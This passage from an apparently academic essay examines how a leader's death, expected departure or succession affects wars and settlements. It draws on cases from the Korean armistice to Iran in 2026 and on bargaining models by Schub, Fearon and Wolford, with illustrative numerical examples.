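When Joseph Stalin died of a stroke on 5 March 1953, the Soviet Union was arming North Korea and China in their war against South Korea and a US-led United Nations force. Armistice talks had begun in July 1951, and by the spring of 1952 the main obstacle was the fate of prisoners who did not want to go home. China and North Korea insisted on getting every prisoner back, while the United States refused to return anyone by force. Stalin encouraged his allies to hold out. In August 1952 he told Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, that the war was wearing on the Americans and that the North Koreans had lost nothing but casualties.

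On 19 March, two weeks after Stalin's death, the Soviet government resolved to seek an end to the Korean War and drafted messages to its allies explaining how. On 30 March, Zhou publicly proposed that a neutral state take the prisoners who refused to go home. The negotiators agreed on what to do with the prisoners in June and signed the armistice on 27 July.

The men who took over in Moscow, among them Georgy Malenkov, Lavrenty Beria and Vyacheslav Molotov, had been Stalin's closest lieutenants. The Communist Party, the army and the secret police continued. The policy therefore changed when the leader did, although the coalition was almost the same and the institutions were the same. Stalin's stroke was unrelated to the fighting in Korea, so this case avoids the usual concern that a failing war removed the leader.

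Another change of leader complicates the case. Dwight Eisenhower, who had promised voters that he would go to Korea and look for a way out, replaced Harry Truman as US president on 20 January. His administration later claimed that it had forced the Chinese to settle by hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. But the best-known hint dates from May, and Zhou had made the crucial concession in March. Eisenhower also kept Truman's position on the prisoners, so the important change in position came from the communist side. Mao Zedong and Kim Il Sung, who were running the war on that side, both remained in power. Kim had wanted to stop since 1952, and the war was a heavy burden on China, which suggests that Stalin's death removed an obstacle to a peace that his allies were already prepared to accept.

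The armistice did not end the rivalries behind the war. The United States and the Soviet Union opposed each other for more than three decades afterwards, and North and South Korea have never signed a peace treaty. The leader's death stopped the fighting but left the coalition and the institutions in place, which fits the view that ending a rivalry takes more than a change of leader.

### Savimbi and the Angolan ceasefire

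UNITA signed the Angolan ceasefire on 4 April 2002, 41 days after government troops killed its leader, Jonas Savimbi. Peace came sooner than it had after Stalin's death, but the case is much weaker evidence that a leader's death brings peace, because UNITA was already in military decline. Its army was short of food and fuel, and international sanctions had made it harder to sell diamonds and buy weapons.

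Events inside UNITA still suggest that Savimbi himself was part of the obstacle to peace. His deputy, António Dembo, died within days of him, and the secretary-general, Paulo Lukamba Gato, took over. Gato and the generals who negotiated the ceasefire had served under Savimbi, so UNITA's leadership was largely unchanged when it made peace. President José Eduardo dos Santos and his party also stayed in power. UNITA did change from an army into an opposition party, but that was a result of the settlement.

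The generals might have given up at about the same time if Savimbi had lived, since their supplies would have run out anyway. But he had ordered rivals within UNITA killed, so an officer who favoured surrender would have taken a serious risk by saying so. His death made it safer to act on a view that some officers may have held for months.

Stalin's lieutenants had been in a similar position. In both cases the coalition seems to have changed its policy without changing its members, because a leader they feared was gone. Data that record only whether a new group has taken power would not show this change. The explanation would also account for why some deaths matter and others don't, since removing a leader should bring peace only where the people around him already want it. But it is easy to apply in hindsight, because frightened lieutenants hide their opinions, and outsiders usually learn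 what they wanted only from what they do after the leader dies.

### Khamenei and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, in 2026, but his coalition was prepared to keep fighting. He died with other senior officials in an airstrike on 28 February, in the first hour of the war. His son Mojtaba succeeded him, although most Iranians barely knew Mojtaba, according to Al-Monitor's *Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Beyond Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, who are other Iranian leaders killed* (2026) lists others who were killed, including Mohammad Pakpour, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards, and Ali Larijani, the security chief. Ahmad Vahidi, a former defence minister, replaced Pakpour, and Iran went on fighting.

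The campaign changed Iran's ruler, but most of the system around him kept working, although President Donald Trump claimed in March that it had achieved regime change. Days after the killing, Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations judged that the army and the Revolutionary Guards remained united, as Hindustan Times' *Khamenei's death shakes Islamic Republic, Iran switches to survival mode* reported. Iranian officials had been preparing for another war and for Khamenei's possible assassination since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied natural deaths, but their explanation fits here too, because the people who had depended on Khamenei still had reason to defend the regime.

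The number of days between a leader's death and a ceasefire is a poor guide to whether the death caused the ceasefire. On 7 April, 38 days after Khamenei's death, Trump announced that he would suspend the bombing for two weeks on condition that Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz (quoted in The Western Journal's *Now That There's a Ceasefire*, 2026). On 15 June the two governments announced a deal to halt the conflict. UNITA took 41 days to sign a ceasefire after Savimbi's death, slightly longer than the gap in Iran. Yet Savimbi's death is credited with ending a war, while Khamenei's is cited as an example of a regime's resilience.

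UNITA fought in Angola for decades under Savimbi, so its conduct while he was alive is on record. The 2026 war began with Khamenei's death, so nobody can observe how he would have fought it. The closest comparison is the war of June 2025, which stopped after 12 days with Khamenei still in power. Iran could therefore stop fighting without a new supreme leader, and in 2026 it had a new one within days but fought on for weeks. The 2025 war was smaller and had different aims, so it cannot show that Khamenei would have settled the 2026 war sooner than his son did.

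## Waiting for a rival to leave, and how time horizons affect peace

The United States and Israel killed Ali Khamenei when he was 86, although they could have waited for old age to remove him. In other disputes, a government may have reason to tolerate a peace it would otherwise abandon because it expects a rival leader to die or leave office. If so, a change of ruler can affect a conflict years before the change happens.

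### Paying for peace until the rival goes

Robert Schub's *When Prospective Leader Turnover Promotes Peace* (2020) starts from the point that peace can be expensive, because a state facing an armed rival has to pay for its own deterrent every year. This shrinks the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. In the earlier example of the disputed province, both sides preferred peace if the stronger state got between 50 and 70. If keeping the peace also requires each side to spend 6 on arms that a war would make unnecessary, the range narrows to 56–64. If each side has to spend more than 10, the range disappears.

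The cost of maintaining an army in peacetime rises and falls mainly because leaders change, according to a summary of Schub's argument by the news outlet The World. Neighbours could spend less on their armies under a conciliatory successor but would have to spend more under a warlike one. A state that finds peace expensive might therefore attack a rival leader who seems likely to stay in power indefinitely but tolerate one who may soon be gone.

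The following numbers illustrate the idea, although they are not Schub's model. Peace costs a state 3 a year under the present rival and would cost 1 a year under any successor. War costs 40 once and ends the rivalry. The discount factor is 0.95. If the rival never leaves, peace costs 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60 in today's terms, so war is cheaper. If the rival has a 0.1 chance of leaving each year, the cost of peace, V, satisfies

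V = 3 + 0.95(0.9V + 0.1 × 20),

where 20 is the cost in today's terms of paying 1 a year for ever. V comes to about 34, so peace is now cheaper. The switch comes when the yearly chance of departure is 1 in 19, which means a rival who can expect to stay another nineteen years on average.

The prospect of a rival's departure can preserve peace even if he never leaves. If he has a 0.1 chance of leaving each year, he has about a 35% chance of still being in power ten years later. The state will have kept the peace throughout, because it faces the same calculation every year. The prospect of departure should matter only where peace brings large losses. If the state lost less than 2 a year from peace under the present rival, it would lose less than it would from war, even if he stayed forever.

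In Schub's model the effect can hold even if the state doesn't expect a better successor on average, because the state gains the full benefit of a good successor and can use war to limit the harm from a bad one. In a variation on the example, the next leader, who will stay for good, is equally likely to make peace cost 1 a year or 5 a year, so the average is still 3. If peace would cost 5 a year, the state can fight at a cost of 40 instead of bearing that yearly cost for ever, which amounts to 100. Its expected cost after the change of leader is therefore 30, halfway between 20 for peace with the better leader and 40 for war. Waiting is then better than fighting now if the yearly chance that the current leader leaves is above about 10.5%.

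This holds only if war would be no worse later than it is now. If a bad successor would also raise the losses from war from 40 to 60, the expected loss after the change is 40 and waiting is never worthwhile. A state that expects its rival's next leader to be stronger or more hostile may attack before that leader takes over.

A government waiting for a rival leader to leave holds off attacking, but if the two sides are already at war, it may fight on in the hope that the next leader will offer better terms. If Frederick of Prussia had given up East Prussia to make peace with Elizabeth of Russia in late 1761, he would have lost a province that her successor, Peter III, returned for nothing a few months later.

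### Rivals that change leaders often

Schub tested the argument by comparing wars between rivals with how often each side changed its leader and how much it spent on its military. He took heavy military spending by a rival as a sign that peace with it is costly, and frequent past turnover as a sign that the present leader will probably not last long.

The World reports that states were less likely to go to war with a rival that spent heavily if that rival changed leaders often. Two changes in the previous ten years were associated with a yearly risk of war about 2 percentage points lower than no changes. When the rival spent little, turnover had no measurable effect. With an invented baseline risk of 3% a year, a drop to 1% would cut the chance of at least one war in ten years from 26% to just under 10%.

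Democracies change leaders often and seldom fight each other, so some of this difference might come from elections rather than waiting. But elections would not easily explain why the difference appears only when the rival has an expensive army, as Schub's model predicts.

Past turnover is also a rough guide to how long a government expects a rival leader to stay. Iran had not changed its supreme leader since 1989, so someone looking only at recent changes would have expected Khamenei to stay, despite his age. Even when a leader is likely to leave, a government gains little by waiting if the successor will probably come from the same circle and want the same things. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that regimes usually survive a dictator's natural death, so Khamenei's enemies had limited reason to expect better peace terms by waiting.

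### Ageing dictators and their domestic opponents

Opponents inside a country can also wait. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argues that parties that lose an election accept the result because they might win the next one. *Elderhood and compliance* (Magni Berton and Panel, 2014) extends this argument to dictatorships. Where no election or party congress can remove a ruler, his opponents can rebel or wait for him to die, and the older he is, the shorter the wait they expect.

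Their data cover 149 countries from 1946 to 2001. They count a civil war once fighting between the government and an organised opponent kills at least 25 people. They exclude separatist wars, which a new ruler in the capital might not settle, and this leaves 171 outbreaks. They predicted that a ruler's age would matter only in what they call weakly institutionalised autocracies, which are civilian dictatorships that are neither monarchies nor single-party states. Their reasoning was that juntas and ruling parties have their own ways of replacing a leader, and that when a king dies, another member of his family takes the throne.

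| Regime | Civil wars begun | Odds of civil war for each extra year of the ruler's age | Odds in a year with a change of leader, against other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 39 | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Military dictatorship | 62 | No detectable change | 4.2 times as high |
| Single-party regime | 18 | No detectable change | 4.7 times as high |
| Monarchy | 6 | 27% higher | Not estimated |
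| Weakly institutionalised autocracy | 46 | 5% lower | 5.3 times as high |

The prediction held everywhere except in monarchies, which had only six outbreaks, too few to learn much from. The analysis controls for the ruler's time in power, so the result is not simply due to old dictators having had longer to crush their opponents.

The size of the effect is less certain. When Magni Berton and Panel analyse all regimes together, the odds in weakly institutionalised autocracies fall by about 3% for each year of the ruler's age, and they calculate that an 80-year-old faces about a quarter of the risk of a 30-year-old. Under the 5% estimate in the table, the 80-year-old's risk would be about a fifteenth of the 30-year-old's. They also put the risk in these autocracies at roughly seven times that in other regimes, but this figure probably applies to a hypothetical ruler aged zero, because the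 gap in their model shrinks with each year of age and would close by the ruler's mid-sixties.

The researchers' evidence doesn't show why would-be rebels held back. Some may have hoped for a better ruler, while others may have feared chaos after the old one died. They had some reason to fear it, because in every kind of dictatorship for which the researchers could estimate the risk, civil war was much more likely to begin in a year when the leader changed. Part of this link could exist because a civil war can topple a ruler within the same year. The researchers measured the ruler's age on 1 January to avoid this problem, but it could still affect their figures for leadership changes. Still, opponents who wait for a dictator to die may only be postponing the fight until the succession.

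An old ruler may also choose conflict himself. Magni Berton and Panel cite research in which older leaders were more likely than younger ones to get into militarised disputes with other states, except in personalist regimes, where one man dominates. In those regimes, the risk fell with age. They resemble the autocracies in which older rulers face fewer civil wars. But foreign governments waiting for a ruler to die would explain only part of the lower risk of disputes, because the ruler can start them too.

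### How patience sustains a bargain and delays it

Waiting for a rival to leave makes sense only for someone who cares about the years after the rival has gone. Game theorists usually regard such patience as good for peace, and the standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if they play indefinitely, each can threaten to defect forever once the other defects. Cooperating is then worth 3/(1 − δ) and defecting is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, which is higher for more patient players. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ is 0.5 or more.

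The game takes the terms of cooperation as given, but real governments have to agree on them first. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argues that patience can make agreement harder. In his model, two states choose between two possible deals, one better for each side. Both prefer either deal to none, but each holds out hoping the other will concede, and both lose something until they agree. Once one side concedes, they carry out the deal under the same threat of permanent defection as in the prisoner's dilemma.

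A patient state gains more from holding out, because it will enjoy the better terms for years and those years count for more. Delay also costs it less, because an agreement next year is worth nearly as much as one today. If the dispute isn't settled at once, the average time to agreement is

g / [r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − g)],

where g is the gap between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are what the states lose each year without one, and r is the discount rate, which is lower for more patient states. Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, compared with having no deal (g = 1, and both costs are 5). At a discount rate of 10% a year, the average wait is one year, and the two sides agree within a year 63% of the time. At 2% the average wait rises to five years, and they agree within the first year only 18% of the time. For all that waiting, neither side can expect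 to do better on average than if it had conceded at once, because the cost of the delay uses up the value of the chance of winning.

Patience also affects whether states have anything to bargain over. Very impatient states can't enforce any deal, so they have no reason to negotiate seriously. Slightly more patient states may be able to enforce only one of the two deals, which leaves them nothing to argue about. Each side has a reason to hold out only when both deals are enforceable. Lopsided deals take the most patience to enforce, because the side that did badly has more reason to cheat. Greater patience therefore gives states more to argue over, as well as more reason to keep whatever deal they reach.

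In Fearon's model, enforcement depends on the discount rate multiplied by the time it takes to detect and answer a breach. Better monitoring that halves this time therefore helps enforcement as much as halving the discount rate. Unlike greater patience, it doesn't lengthen the wait for an agreement unless it makes a second deal enforceable where only one was before.

The result depends on how the states bargain. Fearon allows only two deals, and his model also has outcomes in which one side concedes immediately. If the states could agree on a compromise between the two deals, and each knew how much the other loses from delay, most models predict immediate agreement, however patient the states are. If they don't know each other's losses, some models still predict long delays, because a state that loses less from delay has to hold out to prove it, and patient states have to hold out longer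 to prove the same thing. Other models predict almost no delay. So patience sometimes makes bargaining slower, but we can't work out how often from theory alone.

Fearon finds some support for his model in studies of real negotiations, in which governments seem to struggle more over who will back down than over whether the other side will cheat. But he warns that these studies are a biased sample, because governments rarely start serious talks unless they expect to be able to enforce the result. The studies therefore miss cases in which fear of cheating prevented talks. He also thinks his model explains the early arms competition of the Cold War better than the theory that patience simply helps. Under that theory, limiting arms should have been easier because both superpowers expected to face each other for decades.

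### When patience favours war

Patience can also make war more attractive. In the example of the departing rival, a state with a discount factor of 0.95 loses 60 by keeping peace with a rival who never leaves, but would lose only 40 by going to war. At 0.9, the same peace loses it only 30, so the less patient state keeps the peace. War brings a large loss now and avoids smaller losses later, so only a state that cares about the distant future will choose it.

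*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) shows that two states can go to war even if neither misjudges the other. If winning today gives a state an advantage that compounds over time, a peaceful settlement means giving up the chance of a permanent lead.

Another invented example shows how this works. Two states share a prize worth 10 every year. Each gets 5 but spends 2 on arms to protect its share, which leaves 3. A war would halve this year's prize and give each side an even chance of winning all of it. The winner would keep the whole prize for ever and never need arms again. Both still pay for arms this year, so in the year of the war each side can expect 0.5 × 5 − 2 = 0.5, and in every later year 0.5 × 10 = 5. War is better than sharing if

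0.5 + 5δ/(1 − δ) > 3/(1 − δ),

which means a discount factor above about 0.56. At 0.4, sharing is worth 5 and war about 3.8. At 0.9, sharing is worth 30 and war 45.5.

The cost of arms drives this result. War decides who gets the prize but destroys part of it, so both sides would always do better to share if they had no arms to pay for. If arms cost 0.5 a year instead of 2, war is the better choice only when the discount factor is above about 0.83. Patient rivals could therefore avoid war if they could reliably limit their weapons. *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2005) identifies two reasons for conflict in such countries, the inability to enforce long-term agreements on arms and the lasting effect of a war on each side's position. *An economic approach to analyzing civil wars* (Skaperdas, 2008) gives concern for the future as one reason the parties to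 a civil war sometimes do not settle.

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) reports a laboratory test of the theory in which open conflict became more likely as the future became more important. People therefore respond to this incentive when an experimenter creates it, but the experiment doesn't show how often winning a real war brings the decisive and lasting advantage that creates this incentive. Israel, for example, won the 1967 war in six days but was at war with Egypt and Syria again in 1973.

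The effect of patience on peace seems to depend mainly on whether the loser will still be there to retaliate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheated player survives and can punish the cheat for ever, so a patient player has a lot to lose by cheating, but in the model of war for a lasting advantage, the loser can no longer retaliate. In *Why Does the Folk Theorem Not Seem to Work When It Is Mostly Needed*, Caroburnett, Galiani and Torrens ask why states that deal with each other repeatedly so rarely settle into a lasting peace without arms. One factor in their model is the opportunity to wipe out an opponent.

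When neither of two rivals can eliminate the other, patience may help them return to peace after a war. In *A dynamic theory of war and peace* (2010), Yared models an aggressive country that demands concessions from a weaker neighbour. If the concessions don't arrive, the aggressor cannot tell whether the neighbour was unable to pay or refused to. Yared's example is the United States, which agreed to pay tribute to the Barbary states of North Africa for the safe passage of its ships but repeatedly failed to, partly because Congress resisted. The aggressor has to fight occasionally, or the neighbour would always claim it couldn't pay. If both countries are patient, war is very destructive and concessions are easy to make, they can keep returning to peace after each war. Otherwise they end up permanently at war. Fear of that outcome keeps the neighbour making concessions, but only if its government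 cares about the distant future.

### Whether short reigns make states impatient

Rulers are replaced much more often than states are, and this can lead them to break a settlement without deterring them from a war of conquest. In an invented example, a ruler has a discount factor of 0.95 and cares only about what happens while he is in office. If he has a 24% chance of leaving each year, roughly what an average reign of just over four years implies, he behaves as if his discount factor were 0.95 × 0.76, or about 0.72. He would break the settlement in the first section, which needed a discount factor of at least 0.8. But he would still choose the war for a lasting advantage, which needs only 0.56. His yearly chance of leaving would have to be above about 42% to deter him from that war.

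The calculation fits a ruler whose gains and losses end when he leaves, such as a dictator with no heir and no party to protect. It fits less well for Haiti's François Duvalier, who had reason to care what his son would inherit, or for a prime minister who wants her party to win after she retires. A supporting coalition can also lengthen a ruler's horizon. The officers or exporters who keep him in office may expect to remain long after he leaves, and they can punish him now for damaging their future.

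Foreign governments may be able to use short reigns to protect an agreement. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models leader-specific punishment, in which other states refuse to cooperate with a state only while the leader who cheated remains in office. Citizens who want cooperation to resume then have a reason to remove that leader, and they will do so if it isn't too difficult or risky. Other states don't punish his successor for the cheating. The citizens' patience matters most here, mainly because they will live with the consequences whoever governs. In a dictatorship, they may find it too dangerous to remove the leader, so cooperation can stay suspended for as long as he lives.

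Elections may also make war less tempting for some elected leaders. In the model of Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace*, the fear of losing office restrains leaders from going to war only if they can stand for re-election. If two presidents each have two years left in their terms, the one who can run again has a reason for caution that the one in her final term lacks. *Political Institutions and War Initiation* (Garfinkel, 2010) adds uncertain elections to a model in which the winner of a conflict gains an advantage in future ones. A leader who may not be in office to use that advantage should value it less, unless she cares just as much about what her successor can do with it.

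How a ruler expects to leave office may matter as much as when. Magni Berton and Panel cite work by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans arguing that leaders who expect their opponents to remove them by force have an incentive to start a conflict abroad. A ruler who faces prison or exile may start a war in the hope of staying in power, while one who expects to retire comfortably next year has little to gain from a war he won't be in office to finish.

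## How a change of ruler can undo a settlement

The Habsburg ruler Charles VI spent much of his reign collecting promises that other states would let his daughter, Maria Theresa, inherit his lands undivided. King Frederick William I of Prussia gave his promise in 1728. Both men died in 1740, and by the end of the year Frederick William's son, Frederick II, had invaded Silesia, one of Maria Theresa's richest provinces. He offered her money and an alliance if she would let him keep it. She refused, and the wider war that followed lasted until 1748.

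Schub argues that the prospect of a new ruler can keep a rival patient, but the new ruler's arrival can also endanger a settlement. In 1740, Frederick was breaking a promise he had not made himself, and nobody yet knew how hard Maria Theresa would fight.

### The turnover trap

A leader's resolve is how much she is willing to lose in a conflict before she gives way. Wolford (2007), in *The Turnover Trap*, models bargaining between states whose successive leaders may differ in resolve. In the model, each leader knows her own resolve but her rival does not know it, and her chance of staying in office depends on how she bargains and how any conflict turns out.

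When a new president takes office, a rival may want to know whether she will give way under pressure. It can't rely on what she says, because every new leader has a reason to claim to be tough. So it makes a demand and sees what she does. If she yields, the rival learns that she is weak and makes more demands. Even a president who would rather yield than fight therefore has a reason to resist the first demand. If the rival presses anyway, the two sides may fight a war that neither wanted.

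In an invented example, a rival can make a demand of a new president twice. Each time she concedes, she loses 30 and the rival gains 30. Each time she resists, they fight and the rival loses 10. A resolute president loses only 20 in a fight, so she always resists. An irresolute one loses 40, so she would concede if she faced only one demand. The rival thinks the president is equally likely to be either type.

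If the rival knew which kind of president it faced, the two would never fight. The rival would make demands of an irresolute president, who would yield, and leave a resolute one alone. If the rival didn't know and could make only one demand, it would make that demand, and they would fight half the time. With two possible demands, an irresolute president has a reputation to protect, so she resists the first demand one time in three, and the chance of a fight over it rises to two thirds. If she always resisted, the rival would learn nothing from her resistance and would press again. The chance of a fight in the second round is one third, because the rival has learned something about her and she has no later demand to deter.

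The extra danger therefore depends on two conditions, which are that the rival is unsure of the new leader's resolve and that both sides expect to deal with each other for some time. Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021), in *Same as the Old Boss?*, argue that these conditions coincide only after some kinds of succession. Binghamton University's *Turnover test*, an article based on an interview with Licht, sets out the reasoning for four kinds of new leader:

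| New leader | Is the leader's resolve uncertain? | Is the leader likely to last? | Is a trap likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic leader from the predecessor's party or coalition | Less so, because the same supporters constrain the leader | Yes | No |
| Democratic leader from another party | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autocrat who inherits the predecessor's coalition | Yes, because few people constrain the leader | Yes | Yes |
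| Autocrat who overthrew the predecessor | Yes | Often not | No |

The researchers tested this on disputes between rival states from 1918 to 2007. The probability of escalation fell the longer a leader had been in office, but only for the two kinds of leader they had identified as dangerous. Inexperience alone doesn't seem to explain the early danger, since it should have had the same effect after every kind of succession.

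Policy could explain part of the result. A president from another party may have won office by promising a harder line, and so escalate disputes early for reasons unrelated to her reputation. Leaders who start disastrous conflicts may also lose office sooner, so long-serving leaders would tend to be the more cautious ones. But neither explanation easily accounts for the contrast between autocrats who inherit power and those who seize it.

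Individual examples are less convincing. The 2021 article cites Bashar al-Assad, who succeeded his father as president of Syria in 2000 with a reputation as a mild, Western-educated doctor and later proved willing to fight. But his main war was a civil war that began in 2011, when his rivals had already had years to learn about him. Donald Trump's exchange of threats with Kim Jong Un in 2017 fits the theory better. Trump was a new president from another party, Kim had inherited his regime, and the two met for talks in June 2018. Peter III of Russia also inherited his predecessor's coalition, and his ultimatum to Denmark may have been the kind of bluff Wolford describes.

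Leaders who would suffer from backing down try to avoid disputes in which they might have to, so it is hard to observe a leader being harmed by a lost reputation. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, argue that this biases the historical record against showing that reputations matter. The 2021 study gets around the problem by looking at how the risk of escalation changes over a leader's tenure.

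A new ruler might also be vulnerable for reasons unrelated to reputation. *Leadership Turnover, Domestic Constraints, and International Conflict* (2026) proposes, with evidence from ancient China, that new rulers face constraints at home at first, however strong they are. Unlike the turnover trap, these constraints would matter even if the rival knew how resolved the new ruler was. They could make conflict less or more likely, because a ruler who needs his best troops to guard the capital is less able to invade a neighbour but also less able to defend the frontier. Binghamton University's account of autocrats who seize power assumes that rivals will leave such a ruler alone because he may not last. But a neighbour that wants land more than information about him might attack at once.

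### Attacking before the successor arrives

The prospect of a new leader can also cause a war. *Wars of Succession* (Wolford 2018) considers a state whose rival is led by a dove, a peaceable leader who may soon be replaced by a hawk. The hawk would do better in a war, and can use that stronger position to renegotiate whatever the dove agreed to. The dove cannot bind her successor, so she faces a commitment problem even if her country's army and economy stay the same. If a decisive war now would fix the terms for good, the state may attack the dove even though it knows she wants peace.

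Suppose, for illustration, that two states share a prize worth 100 a year for eleven years. The dove is in power this year, and either she or a hawk will be in power for the other ten. The foreign state would have a 60% chance of winning a war against the dove, so it gets 60 a year in a settlement with her. Against the hawk its chance would be 30%, and it would get 30 a year. A war this year costs the foreign state 100, and the winner keeps the whole prize for all eleven years. Writing h for the chance that the hawk takes over, the foreign state can expect

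peace: 60 + 10 × (60 − 30h) = 660 − 300h

war: 0.6 × 1,100 − 100 = 560.

The foreign state prefers war if h is more than one third. With h at 0.6, peace is worth 480 to it. Even if the dove offered the entire prize this year, peace would be worth only 520, so the foreign state would still attack.

In other models, the threat of a hawkish successor makes foreign states treat a dove more gently. Suppose the foreign state could cut the hawk's chance of taking over from 0.6 to 0.2 by accepting 40 this year instead of 60, because the concession would help the dove at home. Peace would then be worth 580 to the foreign state, and it would do better to make the concession than to fight. The war in Wolford's model is therefore most likely where foreign states can do little to keep the dove in office.

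The war must also settle the dispute so firmly that the hawk cannot reopen it, and few victories do that. Austria ceded Silesia to Frederick by treaty in the 1740s, but it kept trying to recover the province and fought him for it again in the Seven Years' War. A government that doubts its victory would last has much less reason to attack early.

### Whether a settlement binds a successor

In the turnover trap and in Wolford's war against a dove, a settlement depends on the leader who made it. Goemans and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 122 crises between states that had already had at least one crisis with each other. In 78% of these crises, at least one leader had also been involved in an earlier one. They compared how the challenger, the side trying to change the existing situation, finally responded, depending on whether the earlier crisis had ended in a settlement and whether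 the same leader was still in charge.

| Challenger's final response | Same leader, no settlement | Same leader, settlement | New leader, no settlement | New leader, settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 8 (22%) | 11 (28%) | 6 (32%) | 11 (39%) |
| Compromised | 2 (6%) | 12 (31%) | 3 (16%) | 5 (18%) |
| Refused to yield | 26 (72%) | 16 (41%) | 10 (53%) | 12 (43%) |
| All crises | 36 | 39 | 19 | 28 |

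When the same leader returned, refusals fell from 72% of crises without an earlier settlement to 41% of crises with one. Compromise made up most of the difference, and outright compliance rose only slightly. A gap in responses this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if settlements made no difference (p = .007). With a new leader, refusals fell only from 53% to 43%, which could easily be chance (p = .80). Goemans and colleagues conclude that successors disregard old settlements, probably because they are dissatisfied with what their predecessors achieved.

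The figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Only 47 crises involved a new challenger, so settlements might restrain successors just as much even though the data don't show it. The researchers did not test whether the difference between the fall of 31 percentage points and the fall of 10 is statistically significant. A rough calculation from their counts suggests that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four.

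After a settlement, new and returning challengers also refused at almost the same rate, 43% and 41%. The two groups differ mainly in crises with no earlier settlement, where returning challengers were especially likely to refuse. Perhaps new leaders respect old settlements about as much as the people who signed them, while leaders who return for another crisis after an inconclusive one are unusually determined. The data include only crises that recurred, so they leave out the most successful settlements, which neither side challenged again.

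Still, rulers' personal ties have mattered for relations between states. *Mapping Diplomatic Representation in Europe, 1648-1715* (2026) examines 63 successions between 1651 and 1712 and finds that a state's diplomatic missions were 10.5 percentage points more likely to end around a succession than in ordinary years. Excluding successions in years when a major war began or ended did not change the estimate, and there is no clear sign that the link weakened over the period. An ambassador personally represented his monarch, so the monarch's death could end his mission even if relations stayed friendly. The finding therefore shows an interruption of contacts, which is less serious than a broken settlement. But a government that loses its ambassador at another court just as a new ruler arrives will find it harder to learn what that ruler wants.

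The way other states enforce an agreement may also affect how much it depends on individual leaders. If they punish the leader who cheated rather than the country, as in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, the next leader starts with a clean record. But if trust is also tied to the leader, an honest leader's successor has to earn it again, and a settlement that rested on that trust is weakest just after the succession.

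### Successors and peace agreements

Civil wars offer a more direct test because researchers have tracked year by year whether governments kept their promises. *Leadership Changes and Civil War Peace Agreements* (2023) uses data on 34 agreements in 31 countries between 1989 and 2015. Coders gave each provision a yearly score from 0 (nothing done) to 3 (fully carried out). An agreement's score is its total as a percentage of the maximum, so one with 28 provisions and 63 of the possible 84 points scores 75. The average score was 66.

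The study defines an insider as a leader from any party that signed the agreement, including former rebels, so Nelson Mandela counts as an insider when he took over from F. W. de Klerk in 1994, although most researchers would call that a complete change of regime. Across all countries combined, scores were about 3 to 5 points higher under insiders. In democracies the gap was between 15 and 26 points, depending on how the study defined a democracy, and in other countries it was too small to distinguish from chance. The 26-point gap comes from the stricter definition, which leaves only six countries.

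A gap of 3 to 5 points is modest when scores typically vary by more than 20. The study classes the leader as an insider or outsider in every year, whether or not the leader has just changed, so it mostly compares years when a signatory party governed with years when one didn't, and doesn't isolate the effect of turnover. Voters may elect outsiders because an agreement is already failing, in which case the outsider's low score would partly reflect events before the election. Former rebels who win power may also carry out an agreement because it gives them what they fought for, whether or not they feel bound by having signed it.

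In the Philippines, President Fidel Ramos signed an agreement with the Moro National Liberation Front in 1996 and appointed its leader to head a regional development council. Joseph Estrada, an outsider elected in 1998, closed the president's office in Mindanao. He also launched an all-out war against the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separate organisation that had not signed the agreement, and government forces captured one of its major camps in July 2000. Progress on the 1996 agreement resumed under Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, a political ally of Ramos who took over in 2001. The sequence fits the theory, although Estrada neglected the agreement rather than repudiating it.

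Colombia tried to bind future presidents to its agreement with the FARC guerrillas. In October 2017 the constitutional court upheld an amendment that required governments to honour the agreement for the next three presidential terms. Iván Duque, who had campaigned against the deal, won the presidency the following year. He tried to change the special courts the agreement had created for wartime crimes, but Congress and the constitutional court stopped him. The amendment made it much harder for him to break openly with the agreement, even though it could not make him enthusiastic about peace.

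Some relationships seem to survive new leaders without any such protection. Mehrl (2025) found in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* that, between 1950 and 2022, countries did not consistently order fewer weapons from their existing suppliers after a change of leader. This held even when the change brought in a new supporting coalition or took place in a highly personal dictatorship. He had expected orders to fall because suppliers would be less sure how the new government would use the weapons. He counted orders instead of deliveries because weapons that arrive just after a succession usually come from contracts the previous leader signed.

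The expectation seemed reasonable because other research links new leaders to abandoned alliances, changed votes at the United Nations and new trading partners. After the February 2021 coup in Myanmar, several countries that had sold it weapons, including Israel and South Korea, no longer appeared in records of its suppliers, but Russia and China kept selling. Mehrl suggests that governments use arms sales to gain influence, which gives a supplier reason to keep selling to a new leader whose plans it doubts. But a supplier and its customer both gain from the next order, whereas rivals who have settled a dispute often still want what they gave up. The null result is therefore better evidence about partnerships than about settlements between rivals.

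### Rome's four emperors and Andorra's two princes

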